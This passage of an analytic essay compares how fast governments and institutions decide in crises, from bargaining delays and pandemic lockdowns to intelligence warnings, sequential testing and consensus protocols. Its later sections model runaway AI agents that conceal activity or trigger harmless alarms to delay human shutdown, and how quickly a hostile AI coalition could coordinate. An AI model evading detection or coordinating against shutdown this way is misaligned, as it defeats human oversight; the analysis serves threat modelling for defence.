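
chance that the other side gives in × gain from paying the smaller share > cost of waiting

Suppose that whichever of two groups gives in first will pay 80 of every 100 in new taxes and the other will pay 20, so winning is worth 60. If another month of inflation costs a group 3, it will hold out as long as it sees more than a 5% chance that the other side will give in that month. If the split is 55 to 45, winning is worth only 10, and the group will hold out only if it sees more than a 30% chance. If the split is equal, neither group can gain by waiting, so they agree at once. As months pass without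 a concession, each group learns that its opponent is tougher than it had hoped, until one decides that waiting is no longer worth the cost. If both knew from the start which of them inflation hurt more, that group would concede immediately.

The model treats the split as fixed, but real groups can negotiate over it, and a fairer offer might end the delay sooner. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) used the model to guide a study of a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to stabilise their finances during a crisis, at the beginning of a term, with a large majority and with fewer constraints on the executive. This fits the idea that delay ends when waiting becomes harmful or one side becomes dominant, but it does not show that the less constrained governments chose better policies.

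### The pandemic as a test

In early 2020, almost every government faced the threat of COVID-19 within a few weeks. If getting consent slows decisions, autocracies should have imposed restrictions sooner than democracies, because fewer people in an autocracy can block them.

*Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) compared how far Covid-19 had spread when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, ordered lockdowns and shut workplaces. Democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most firmly established democracies were especially slow. The paper concluded that rights are hard to restrict where they are entrenched, a somewhat different explanation from the number of veto players. Yet many democracies adopted the same measures once the threat of death was severe enough, and the large differences among democracies remained unexplained.

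Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*. Here too the stronger democracies were slower. But governments largely copied what other countries had already done, and the stronger democracies were more influenced by them. Copying speeds up decisions because a government can point to its neighbours instead of settling every argument at home, but it can also spread one country's mistake to many others.

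Later work casts doubt on the difference between regimes. Researchers followed 186 countries into 2021, using eight kinds of restriction, three kinds of economic support and several definitions of democracy. They found that more authoritarian governments were neither faster to impose restrictions nor slower to offer support. The earlier studies covered fewer countries or measures, and mostly the first months. Together, the results suggest that political institutions had at most a modest effect on speed in a crisis this visible. They are weaker evidence about threats that governments can still doubt.

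There is less evidence on federal and centralised states. In a federal state, regional governments can act without waiting for the capital, but they can also hold back. California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March 2020, South Carolina did so on 6 April, and several American states never did. Centralised France locked down the whole country on 17 March. The differences among American states correspond to the gap between the first and last members to be ready in the waiting-time example. Two countries are too few to show which system is generally faster, and speed is not the only consideration. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020) that leaving emergencies to states and localities is the safest option for democracy.

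### What deliberation changed in October 1962

The best-documented case for taking time is the Cuban Missile Crisis, because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. On 16 October 1962 he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He called together advisers who became known as the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council). On the first day most of them leaned towards an air strike, and Kennedy said he would certainly take out the missiles.

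Over the following days the advisers raised objections to an air strike. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and any left might be fired. A strike would also kill Soviet soldiers, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might retaliate against Berlin. Some advisers compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor. A naval blockade would give Khrushchev time to back down, and Kennedy could still order a strike if it failed. He settled on the blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

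*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on Robert Kennedy's judgement that a 24-hour deadline would have been far riskier. Kennedy was the president's brother and attorney general, so he was not a neutral witness. The recordings show that on the first day he talked about an invasion and about staging an incident to justify one. He left this out of his memoir. The recordings still support his judgement about the deadline, because they show what the group preferred before it heard the objections.

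The risks were larger than anyone in the room knew. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 soldiers in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and tactical nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion. Deliberation helped by leading to a choice that was easier to reverse, which gave some protection against facts that nobody had discovered.

The week also gave Soviet crews time to keep working, and by 28 October the CIA believed that all 24 launchers for medium-range missiles were operational. Kennedy could wait because not all the missiles were ready when he found out about them and because his government kept the discovery secret for six days.

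ExComm members had no veto, and Kennedy could have ended the discussion at any time. He benefited from their objections without needing their consent. Deliberation and consent usually go together in a legislature, but they are separate uses of time, and a body can shorten one while keeping the other.

### What else the time can buy

*The Costs of Decision-Making* cites the economist Frank Knight, who used to ask when a person should stop weighing an issue and decide. Buchanan and Tullock answered that the person should continue until the burden of further thought outweighs its benefit. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would do 100 units of harm, and each day of review finds half of the flaws that remain. The first day prevents an expected 10 units of harm, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Two days of review are worthwhile if each day of delay does 3 units of harm,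 but even one day is too many if it does 12.

The bank rescue of 2008 shows this kind of error correction in a legislature. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long, covered mortgage-related assets and barred courts from reviewing its decisions. In the week before the first House vote, negotiators in Congress added oversight and let the Treasury buy other financial instruments too. The delay therefore gave the Treasury a power it turned out to need, which it used to buy shares in banks.

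Decision-makers also need information from the people their decision affects. In August 2014, during the Ebola epidemic, Liberia's government sealed off West Point, a crowded district of Monrovia, with almost no warning. Residents cut off from food and work clashed with soldiers, a teenager died, and the government lifted the quarantine after ten days. It might have avoided most of that delay by first spending a few days talking to local leaders. An authoritarian government can lose time in the same way. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on 3 January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new illness, and the authorities did not lock down the city until twenty days later. They imposed the lockdown quickly once they decided on it, but officials had made it harder for the warning to reach the people who could order it.

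People who accept a decision are also more likely to carry it out, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. The pandemic offers weaker evidence that carrying out a decision well matters as much as making it quickly. McMann and Tisch found that all types of regime adopted measures against COVID-19, but that official corruption undermined these measures, especially in countries that mix democratic and authoritarian features. With other factors controlled for, democracies prevented more deaths per person. This evidence concerns honest administration more than consent, and governments differed in how fully they reported deaths.

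### Delay that adds nothing

Comparing the final decision with the first proposal is one way to tell whether a delay was useful. By this test, many delays achieved little. The French prime minister Raymond Poincaré stabilised the currency in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had tried in 1924. Israel's government had earlier rejected many parts of the programme it adopted in 1985. Alesina and Drazen argue that such programmes can succeed later simply because the costs of waiting have made one side give in. While they wait, the groups learn how stubborn their opponents are, but they may learn nothing new about the policy.

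The test is not perfect. A proposal may come through a long debate unchanged because it was sound, and the debate may still have persuaded people to support it. Changes can also be worthless. The Senate added higher deposit insurance to the bank rescue, which had a clear purpose in a banking crisis, but it also added tax breaks that mainly helped to win votes.

Waiting does the most harm when a threat grows exponentially. Jinjarak, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Accounting for Global COVID-19 Diffusion Patterns, January-April 2020* that government measures slowed the growth in deaths and lowered the peak. If infections double every three days, a government that waits a week faces about five times as many as when it began waiting. A week of debate would have to improve the policy a great deal to make up for that.

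More time does not guarantee better scrutiny either, and how a group uses the time can matter more. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, Kennedy's new administration had almost three months to examine the plan, far longer than the ExComm had in 1962. Many of the same people took part in both, but few pressed their doubts about the invasion. The psychologist Irving Janis later used it as a leading example of groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their disagreements. In 1962 Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely.

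In the example of the runaway AI agents, suppose the company and the two governments spent 10 of their 30 hours of decision time checking whether the same servers also ran hospital systems, and 20 arguing about who would compensate the customers. The checks could prevent deaths, but the argument could wait until after the shutdown if each party trusted the others to pay their share.

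## Why does action come late even when a warning came early?

People can start deliberating and bargaining only once they believe there is something to decide, and coming to believe it sometimes takes longer than everything that follows. Just after 7 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching. They telephoned a lieutenant, who told them not to worry because he was expecting a flight of American bombers. Almost an hour after the soldiers detected the aircraft, Japanese planes attacked Pearl Harbor, the main American naval base in the Pacific.

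The commanders in Hawaii also had strategic warning, meaning information about a serious coming threat that arrives early enough to act on. Ten days before the attack, Washington had sent them a message labelled a war warning. It listed places in South-East Asia as the likely targets, so they expected a war but did not expect it to start in Hawaii.

### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) distinguishes signals, clues to what an enemy is about to do, from noise, clues that point elsewhere. In 1941 several government agencies each held some of the signals, mixed with many clues that pointed to a Japanese move south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some signals and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them, so nobody at the centre combined them. On this account, collecting more information may not help, because it can also add noise.

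In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he also mentioned more ordinary failings, such as procrastination and assuming that somebody else is dealing with the problem. He thought that people cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and that by then it is usually too late.

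In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on political leaders. He studied cases including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars, and argued that intelligence services usually did warn their leaders, who did not believe them. Leaders who half believe a warning may also wait for another report before acting, because mobilising an army is expensive and can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. By June 1941 Stalin had received many warnings of a German invasion, but he kept his forces below full readiness for fear of provoking Hitler.

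In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared intelligence failures with successes, which most earlier work had not done. He found that success depended on both precise, tactical intelligence and decision-makers willing to listen. According to a review from Air University Press, he rejected the usual view that the Americans had enough intelligence before Pearl Harbor but misunderstood it. He has a point, since no message that American codebreakers had read by then announced an attack on Hawaii. Six months later, they worked out the target and approximate date of a Japanese attack on Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had his aircraft carriers waiting.

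Willingness to listen is hard to measure separately from the outcome. Historians call Nimitz receptive partly because he acted and turned out to be right. If the codebreakers had been wrong, the same behaviour might have looked gullible. A warning's precision is easier to measure, because one can check whether it named a place and a date without knowing what happened next.

### When people knew and when they believed

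In 1973 Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria was ready to attack. Analysts explained Egypt's build-up as an exercise. Late on 5 October, an Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day. The warning reached Israel's leaders before dawn, and Meir approved a large call-up of reserves that morning. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon. Israel had planned its defence around at least 48 hours of warning, but its leaders accepted the threat only about ten hours before the attack.

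Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's invasion plan, which it code-named "Jericho Wall", but published accounts disagree about when. According to Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, the plan arrived in 2018 and officials dismissed it as unrealistic. DW, reporting on an army investigation, says that military intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* describes a 2022 intelligence report on the plan, but the head of the army's operations division never received a briefing. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote "It is no longer a plan only on paper" in an e-mail quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute. She warned senior intelligence officers that Hamas had practised the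 plan and intended to carry it out.

On the night before Hamas attacked, Israeli agencies noticed the first signs at about 9.30 p.m., but the operations chief did not hear of them until five hours later. At 3.03 a.m. the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, alerted other agencies that several Hamas brigades were activating their phone networks (Michigan Public, 2025). The Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies at 4.30 and sent a team south, but it was far too small for the attack that began at about 6.30. Military intelligence and the army's Southern Command had received at least five warning signs that night, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Officials explained away each one, mostly because similar things had happened before.

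According to Israel National News, a committee that reviewed the army's own investigations concluded that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. That supports Betts more than Dahl, although nobody seems to have known the date in advance. There is less evidence about political leaders. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes a further review of how the military handled the plan, but the reviewers have no mandate to examine politicians.

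In Europe, the dispute before Russia's invasion of Ukraine was mainly about Russia's intentions. Russia did little to hide its troops on the border, The Intercept (2022) reported, but Vladimir Putin's plans for them were harder to establish. The United States began sharing evidence of an invasion plan with its allies in November 2021. European intelligence services refused to believe it, according to a Taipei Times (2026) account based on interviews with more than 100 insiders. By mid-February the American and British embassies had left Kyiv, but French president Emmanuel Macron and German chancellor Olaf Scholz travelled to Moscow that month because they still thought they could dissuade Putin, according to Nasha Niva. Russia invaded on 24 February.

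The sceptics had reasons to doubt that Russia would invade Ukraine. France's chief of defence staff later said that French analysts had expected a conquest to be enormously costly, and they were right. American and British intelligence predicted the invasion but wrongly assumed that Russia would win quickly. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings can succeed to different degrees. The Ukraine warnings fit this well, because they prepared some governments and left others surprised.

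Governments were slow to accept the threat of COVID-19 even though no enemy was trying to deceive them. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the second report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, Baroness Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". The governments of the UK's four nations knew that the virus could infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case, but they did not grasp the urgency, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* dates the change in thinking to around 13 March, when it had become clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

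| Case | Early warning | When leaders accepted it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | King Hussein's warning, 25 September | Early on 6 October | 11 days |
| Israel, 2023 | Intelligence report on the Hamas plan, 2022 | During the attack, 7 October 2023 | at least 9 months |
| Sceptical European governments, Ukraine | American evidence, November 2021 | Invasion, 24 February 2022 | about 3 months |
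| UK, COVID-19 | WHO emergency declaration, 30 January 2020 | About 13 March | 43 days |

Britain took 43 days to accept the warning and another ten to choose and start the lockdown. In 1973 Meir approved the call-up within hours of a warning that her colleagues had doubted for days. These figures depend on which warning we count from, and some of Britain's 43 days were detection time, since limited testing hid how far the virus had spread. But Hallett found that governments again acted too late in the autumn of 2020, when the UK had much better testing and scientists had long predicted a second wave. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and introduced a two-week lockdown 18 days later.

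In an article for HSToday, Dahl saw the same pattern in COVID-19 as in earlier intelligence failures. General warnings came long before the crisis, but there was little specific intelligence until it was too late, and policymakers were unwilling to listen.

### What a week was worth in England

In the Inquiry's *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, published on 20 November 2025, Hallett found that the UK should have locked down a week earlier. She said this would have reduced deaths in England alone by 48%, or about 23,000, up to 1 July 2020.

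The estimate comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Their model moves simulated people from susceptible to infected, and then to recovery, hospital or death. They fitted it to English data on deaths, hospital patients and tests, and allowed the rate of transmission to change at dates such as policy announcements. They concluded that only a national lockdown consistently brought the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, below one. An epidemic shrinks when R is below one. When they reran the model with the measures a week earlier, deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600.

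The model's uncertainty is large. Its 95% interval for deaths with the earlier measures runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so acting earlier could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. An earlier version of the research, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), estimated that deaths would have fallen from 36,700 to 15,700. That is slightly fewer lives saved than in the later version, but a larger share of deaths avoided (57%).

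A more basic objection is that the model may not be able to answer the question. Wood and Wit, in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), rebuilt it and let transmission follow a flexible curve that did not have to bend at policy dates. In their version, R probably fell below one some days before the lockdown. This suggests that milder measures contributed more to the fall in transmission than Knock and colleagues thought, though Wood and Wit did not conclude that lockdowns had no effect. They saw "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many people would have died with different lockdown dates. Among other things, the model left out seasonal effects and most infections caught in hospital, and such gaps matter more when researchers use a model to describe events that never happened.

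In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* raised two further problems with the executive summary. It objected to the claim that modelling "has established" the 48% reduction. It also noted that the summary described only an earlier lockdown, although the model moved both the voluntary restrictions and the lockdown forward by a week. Neil Ferguson, who gave the Inquiry this evidence, had confirmed this to the regulator. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

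The model starts both measures a week earlier, so its figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths is more useful for estimating the harm caused by delaying the whole response than for judging whether England needed a mandatory lockdown on 16 March. It seems reasonable to conclude that an earlier response would have prevented thousands of deaths, but the model cannot support a number that exact.

The estimate also counts only one kind of harm. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that official presentations tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risks from the restrictions. If they are right, some of the reluctance to act in early March was more sensible than it now looks.

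### When doubt is rational

Sometimes the best response to an alarming report is to wait for another one. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for when to stop collecting evidence and decide. It can show how much time a careful government needs to accept a warning.

Suppose the government receives one report a day about a possible threat. Each report is alarming with probability 0.6 if the threat is real and 0.4 if it is not, independently of the others. The government tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reports so far if the threat is real divided by their probability if it is not. The ratio starts at 1. An alarming report multiplies it by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one multiplies it by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

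The government must also choose how often it is willing to be wrong. Let α be the false-alarm rate, the chance of accepting a threat that is not real, and β the miss rate, the chance of dismissing one that is. Wald's rule is approximately

accept the threat when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

dismiss it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

and otherwise wait for the next report. With a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the government accepts at 0.95/0.01 = 95 and dismisses at 0.05/0.99 ≈ 0.0505.

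Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each alarming report adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4055 and each reassuring one subtracts the same amount. If the threat is real, the average report therefore adds

0.6 × 0.4055 − 0.4 × 0.4055 ≈ 0.0811

The total has to reach ln 95 ≈ 4.554 for acceptance or ln 0.0505 ≈ −2.986 for dismissal. When the threat is real it ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so on average it ends at

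0.95 × 4.554 + 0.05 × (−2.986) ≈ 4.177

Dividing this by the average daily gain gives 4.177/0.0811 ≈ 51.5 days. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same calculation gives less than half as many days.

| Step | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for acceptance | 95 | 9.5 |
| Ratio for dismissal | 0.0505 | 0.0556 |
| Logarithms of the two limits | 4.554 and −2.986 | 2.251 and −2.890 |
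| Average total at the end | 4.177 | 1.994 |
| Average number of daily reports | 51.5 | 24.6 |

These averages are slightly too low, because the total moves in whole steps and overshoots the limits. Under the stricter standard, the government accepts the threat once alarming reports outnumber reassuring ones by 12, and dismisses it once reassuring reports outnumber alarming ones by 8. Counting in whole reports, the averages are about 56 and 27.5 days.

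A government that takes seven weeks to accept a real threat may therefore be following a sensible rule. The right false-alarm rate depends on how long the government has to respond and how much harm a mistaken response would do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* similarly analyzes an analyst's choice between raising the alarm now and waiting for more signals, taking into account how quickly the crisis is developing.

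Waiting for certainty is never worthwhile under this rule, because each further tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate takes about 27 more reports, and a rate of zero would take infinitely many. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to make a similar point about military planning. She argues that the idea of an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security, since they may plan to act on a kind of warning that never comes.

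More specific evidence shortens the wait far more than a lower standard does, which supports Dahl's emphasis on precision. If each report had a 0.9 probability of being alarming when the threat was real and 0.1 when it was not, the government would need fewer than four reports on average, even at the 1% standard. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the threat is real adds nothing, however much of it there is. Agents seem to have treated the phones in Gaza as this kind of evidence. The Shin Bet's investigation found that Hamas had gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards and that agents dismissed this because a similar number had gone live a year earlier. But according to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024), far more cards were active this time, and across a wider area. If so, the agents dismissed evidence that should have changed their minds.

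Reports can also repeat one another. If ten agencies all rely on the same source, a government that treats their reports as independent will become confident too soon.

### Hindsight and false alarms

The test starts from a ratio of 1 and does not account for how rare real threats are. Suppose only one in 1,000 scares is real. With the 1% standard, a government that tests all of them will accept about ten false threats for every real one. An official who hears that a warning has passed the test can still reasonably think it is probably false. It may be right to act anyway if a needless response would do little harm and ignoring a real threat would be a disaster.

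People who look back at a catastrophe tend to forget the scares that came to nothing. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told the outcome rated it as more predictable than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. This hindsight bias affects anyone who reads an inquiry report. The phone activations before the 7 October attack now look like an obvious warning, but earlier activations had turned out to be exercises.

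The sceptics in the other cases had also seen false alarms. In the spring of 1973 Israel took costly precautions against an Egyptian attack that did not come, and the head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely, gained credibility by being right. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced that it was withdrawing them. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur.

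False warnings also damage trust in whoever gave them. Bayoumi argues in *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine* that the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were a large part of why European capitals ignored the warnings about Ukraine. This is an opinion piece, and sceptics had other reasons too, such as the French argument about costs. Still, a government that remembers Iraq would be right to give an American report less weight, and so to need more reports to be convinced.

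A public warning that prevents an attack can make later warnings less credible, a problem RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* compares to the boy who cried wolf. The United States and Britain repeatedly warned in public that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly to disrupt its plans. If the publicity had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion, the warnings would have looked false, and people might have doubted the next ones more.

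### Believing in a threat from AI

Institutions don't shorten this delay by voting or signing orders faster. In the example of the runaway AI agents, people had 72 hours to stop them, and detection, decision and execution together took 62. That left 10 hours for acceptance. Suppose the managers receive a report every hour instead of every day, with the same probabilities as in Wald's test. They would need about 51 hours on average to accept the warning at the 1% standard and about 25 at the 10% standard, so they would usually be too late either way. If the company and the two governments could decide instantly, there would be 40 hours for acceptance. That would usually be enough time at the 10% standard but usually too little at the 1% standard.

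Better evidence would help more. If hourly reports were as specific as in the 0.9 and 0.1 case, the managers would need less than four hours on average, and the shutdown would normally happen in time without anyone rushing the decision. But strange software behaviour usually comes from an ordinary fault, so many early signs would be weak, like those people missed before AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

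An opponent can also weaken the evidence. Suppose the agents hide some of their activity, so that a real threat produces an alarming report with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6. At the 1% standard, the average wait rises from about 51 hours to about 205, or eight and a half days. Halving the difference between the probability of an alarming report when the threat is real and the probability when it isn't roughly quadruples the wait. The agents could cause nearly the same delay by setting off harmless alarms, as armies do when they hold repeated exercises before an attack.

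These calculations assume that the managers know how much the agents are hiding. If they don't, they will keep using the original test, which gives alarming and reassuring reports equal weight. Half of the reports are now alarming, so neither kind tends to pull ahead except by chance. The managers dismiss the threat if reassuring reports lead by 8 and accept it if alarming reports lead by 12, so they would dismiss the real threat 60% of the time, although they designed the test to miss only 5%.

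## How fast could a unified AI coalition decide in principle?

The runaway agents also need time to work out a good proposal, agree on it and carry it out. With today's models, working out a good proposal would probably take minutes or hours. Once a proposal exists, agreeing on it can take less than a second, even for agents on different continents. Carrying it out can take anything from milliseconds to years.

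### Agreeing on a proposal

Large online services keep the same data on several servers, so the others can carry on if one fails. To keep the copies consistent, engineers use consensus protocols, rules for exchanging messages until a group of machines agrees. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a protocol designed to be easier to understand than its well-known predecessor, Paxos.

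Raft typically runs on five servers. Each keeps a log, which is a numbered list of commands. One server is the leader and the other four are followers. A decision takes four steps:

1. The leader receives a command and adds it to the end of its log.
2. It sends the command to all the followers at once.
3. Each follower checks that its log matches the leader's up to that point, adds the command and confirms.
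4. When two followers have confirmed, three of the five servers hold the command. The leader then treats it as final, carries it out and lets the followers know.

If the leader crashes, its regular messages stop. Each follower waits for a random time, usually between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and the first to finish requests votes from the others. Each server can vote once per election, and only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. The winner needs three of the five votes, and any two groups of three servers overlap, so at least one voter holds the latest final command. A candidate without this command can't get that server's vote, so the group never loses a decision when it changes leaders.

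The random waits keep the followers from all standing for election at once and splitting the vote. When Ongaro and Ousterhout gave every server the same wait, replacing a crashed leader took more than ten seconds. Adding five milliseconds of randomness cut the median time to 287 milliseconds.

Over long distances, the speed of light sets the limit. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre, and the far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away, so a message and its reply need at least 200 milliseconds. Real cables take detours, which add to the delay. In June 2025, Microsoft measured a median round trip of 335 milliseconds between its data centres in Brazil and Singapore, and 393 milliseconds between those in New Zealand and South Africa.

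A leader in Virginia with followers in London, São Paulo, Tokyo and Singapore would receive their replies after 79, 119, 165 and 223 milliseconds, by Microsoft's figures. It would have a majority after 119 milliseconds, when São Paulo confirms, and would not need to wait for Tokyo or Singapore. Replacing a crashed leader would take longer. Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend that followers wait about ten times as long as an exchange of messages takes before they call an election, or about two seconds here.

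This is agreement only in a narrow sense, because a Raft follower checks whether a command fits its log, not whether the command is a good idea. A coalition could agree this fast only if its members accepted whatever the leader proposed or had already considered the proposal.

### When members fail or lie

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group will reach a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one member may stop without warning. The others cannot tell whether a silent member has stopped or is only slow, so they risk either waiting forever or contradicting something it has already decided.

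Fischer and colleagues first showed that the members' starting preferences cannot always settle the outcome. Suppose each member starts with a preference for 0 or 1, and these preferences always settled the outcome. Some sets of preferences would then lead to 0 and others to 1. If we turn one set into the other by changing one member at a time, at some point a single member's change switches the outcome. But if that member stops before sending anything, the rest cannot tell the two sets apart and must decide the same way in both cases, which contradicts the assumption. Fischer and colleagues then showed that an unlucky order of messages can keep the outcome open at every later step, so the group may never decide.

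They added that this does not make the problem unsolvable in practice. Engineers can assume that messages usually arrive within some limit, or accept a procedure that finishes with probability 1. Raft relies on its waiting times to keep making decisions. If messages arrive too late, its servers may stop deciding, but they never make contradictory decisions.

People could slow or stop a hostile coalition's decisions by delaying or blocking its messages. Cutting off two of five Raft servers would achieve little, because the other three still form a majority. Cutting off three would prevent new decisions, though the servers could still act on old ones.

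Members that lie cause more trouble than members that stop working. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors. With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can prevent reliable agreement. If the commander tells Lieutenant A to attack, and Lieutenant B says the commander told him to retreat, A cannot tell whether the commander or B is lying. A has to obey the commander in case B is the traitor, and B has to obey the commander for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore make one attack and the other retreat.

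A fourth general solves the problem, because each lieutenant can then compare three reports and follow the majority. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. Lamport and colleagues showed that unforgeable signatures remove this limit, since nobody can then misreport an order. But their solution assumes that members can tell when a message is missing.

On the internet, a late message looks just like a missing one. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a protocol for such networks, where the minimum is 3f + 1 members even with signatures. If f of n members may stay silent, the group must be able to decide after n − f replies. The silent members may be honest but slow, in which case as many as f of the replies could be lies. The honest replies must outnumber the lies:

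(n − f) − f > f, so n > 3f

A coalition of 100 could therefore tolerate at most 33 traitors. Protecting against them takes little time. Castro and Liskov's protocol needs two round trips for a decision that changes something, which take less than 0.8 seconds in total even between New Zealand and South Africa. A file service built on the protocol was only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

The number of messages is a bigger obstacle for large groups, because almost every member sends a message to every other member in each stage of voting. A group of 100 members would send about 10,000 messages per stage, and a group of 10,000 would send about 100 million. A large coalition would do better to leave most decisions to a small committee.

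### Working out a good proposal

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each member of a coalition writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and argument about a proposal, at 100 tokens a second, a round of deliberation takes just over eight minutes. In English, 50,000 tokens are about 37,500 words. A person speaks about 150 words a minute and reads about 240, so saying that much would take about four hours and reading it about two and a half.

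| Speaker, reader or model | Tokens per second | Time for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | about 3 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Person reading | about 5 | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard service | about 54 | about 15 minutes |
| Model in the example | 100 | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fastest service | up to 750 | 67 seconds |

The fastest rate comes from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which describes a service up to 14 times as fast as the standard one. Dividing 750 by 14 gives the standard rate. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic was also offering a version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that ran 2.5 times faster. The highest price he quoted, for very long inputs, was $225 per million tokens of output, or about $11 for one member's 50,000 tokens.

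AI systems also have to choose between fast answers and good ones. Users can often set how much a model reasons before it answers. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the four entries with the shortest time per task all use a low setting, while the most intelligent ones use high or maximum settings. Like a cabinet, a coalition in a hurry could skip deliberation and make worse decisions.

The AI coalition's speed advantage over people grows with the size of the group, because people in a meeting have to take turns. Ten people who each spoke 37,500 words would need almost 42 hours, while ten copies of a model can write the same amount in eight minutes by working simultaneously.

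The copies then have to read what the others wrote. Models read much faster than they write, but long texts still slow them down. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* compared how long four models took to start answering. For the two GPT-5.6 models, each additional input token added more delay than the one before, while for the two Claude models each token added nearly the same delay.

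A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. The limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was a million tokens, which one round among 20 members would fill. A larger coalition would need summaries or committees, and could lose an important objection in the process, as human organisations do.

If the ExComm had debated Cuba for eight hours on each of the five days before Kennedy settled on a blockade, its members would have spoken about 360,000 words. A model would need 80 minutes to write that much at 100 tokens a second, or under 11 minutes at 750. But the ExComm also spent part of that week waiting for reconnaissance aircraft to bring back new photographs.

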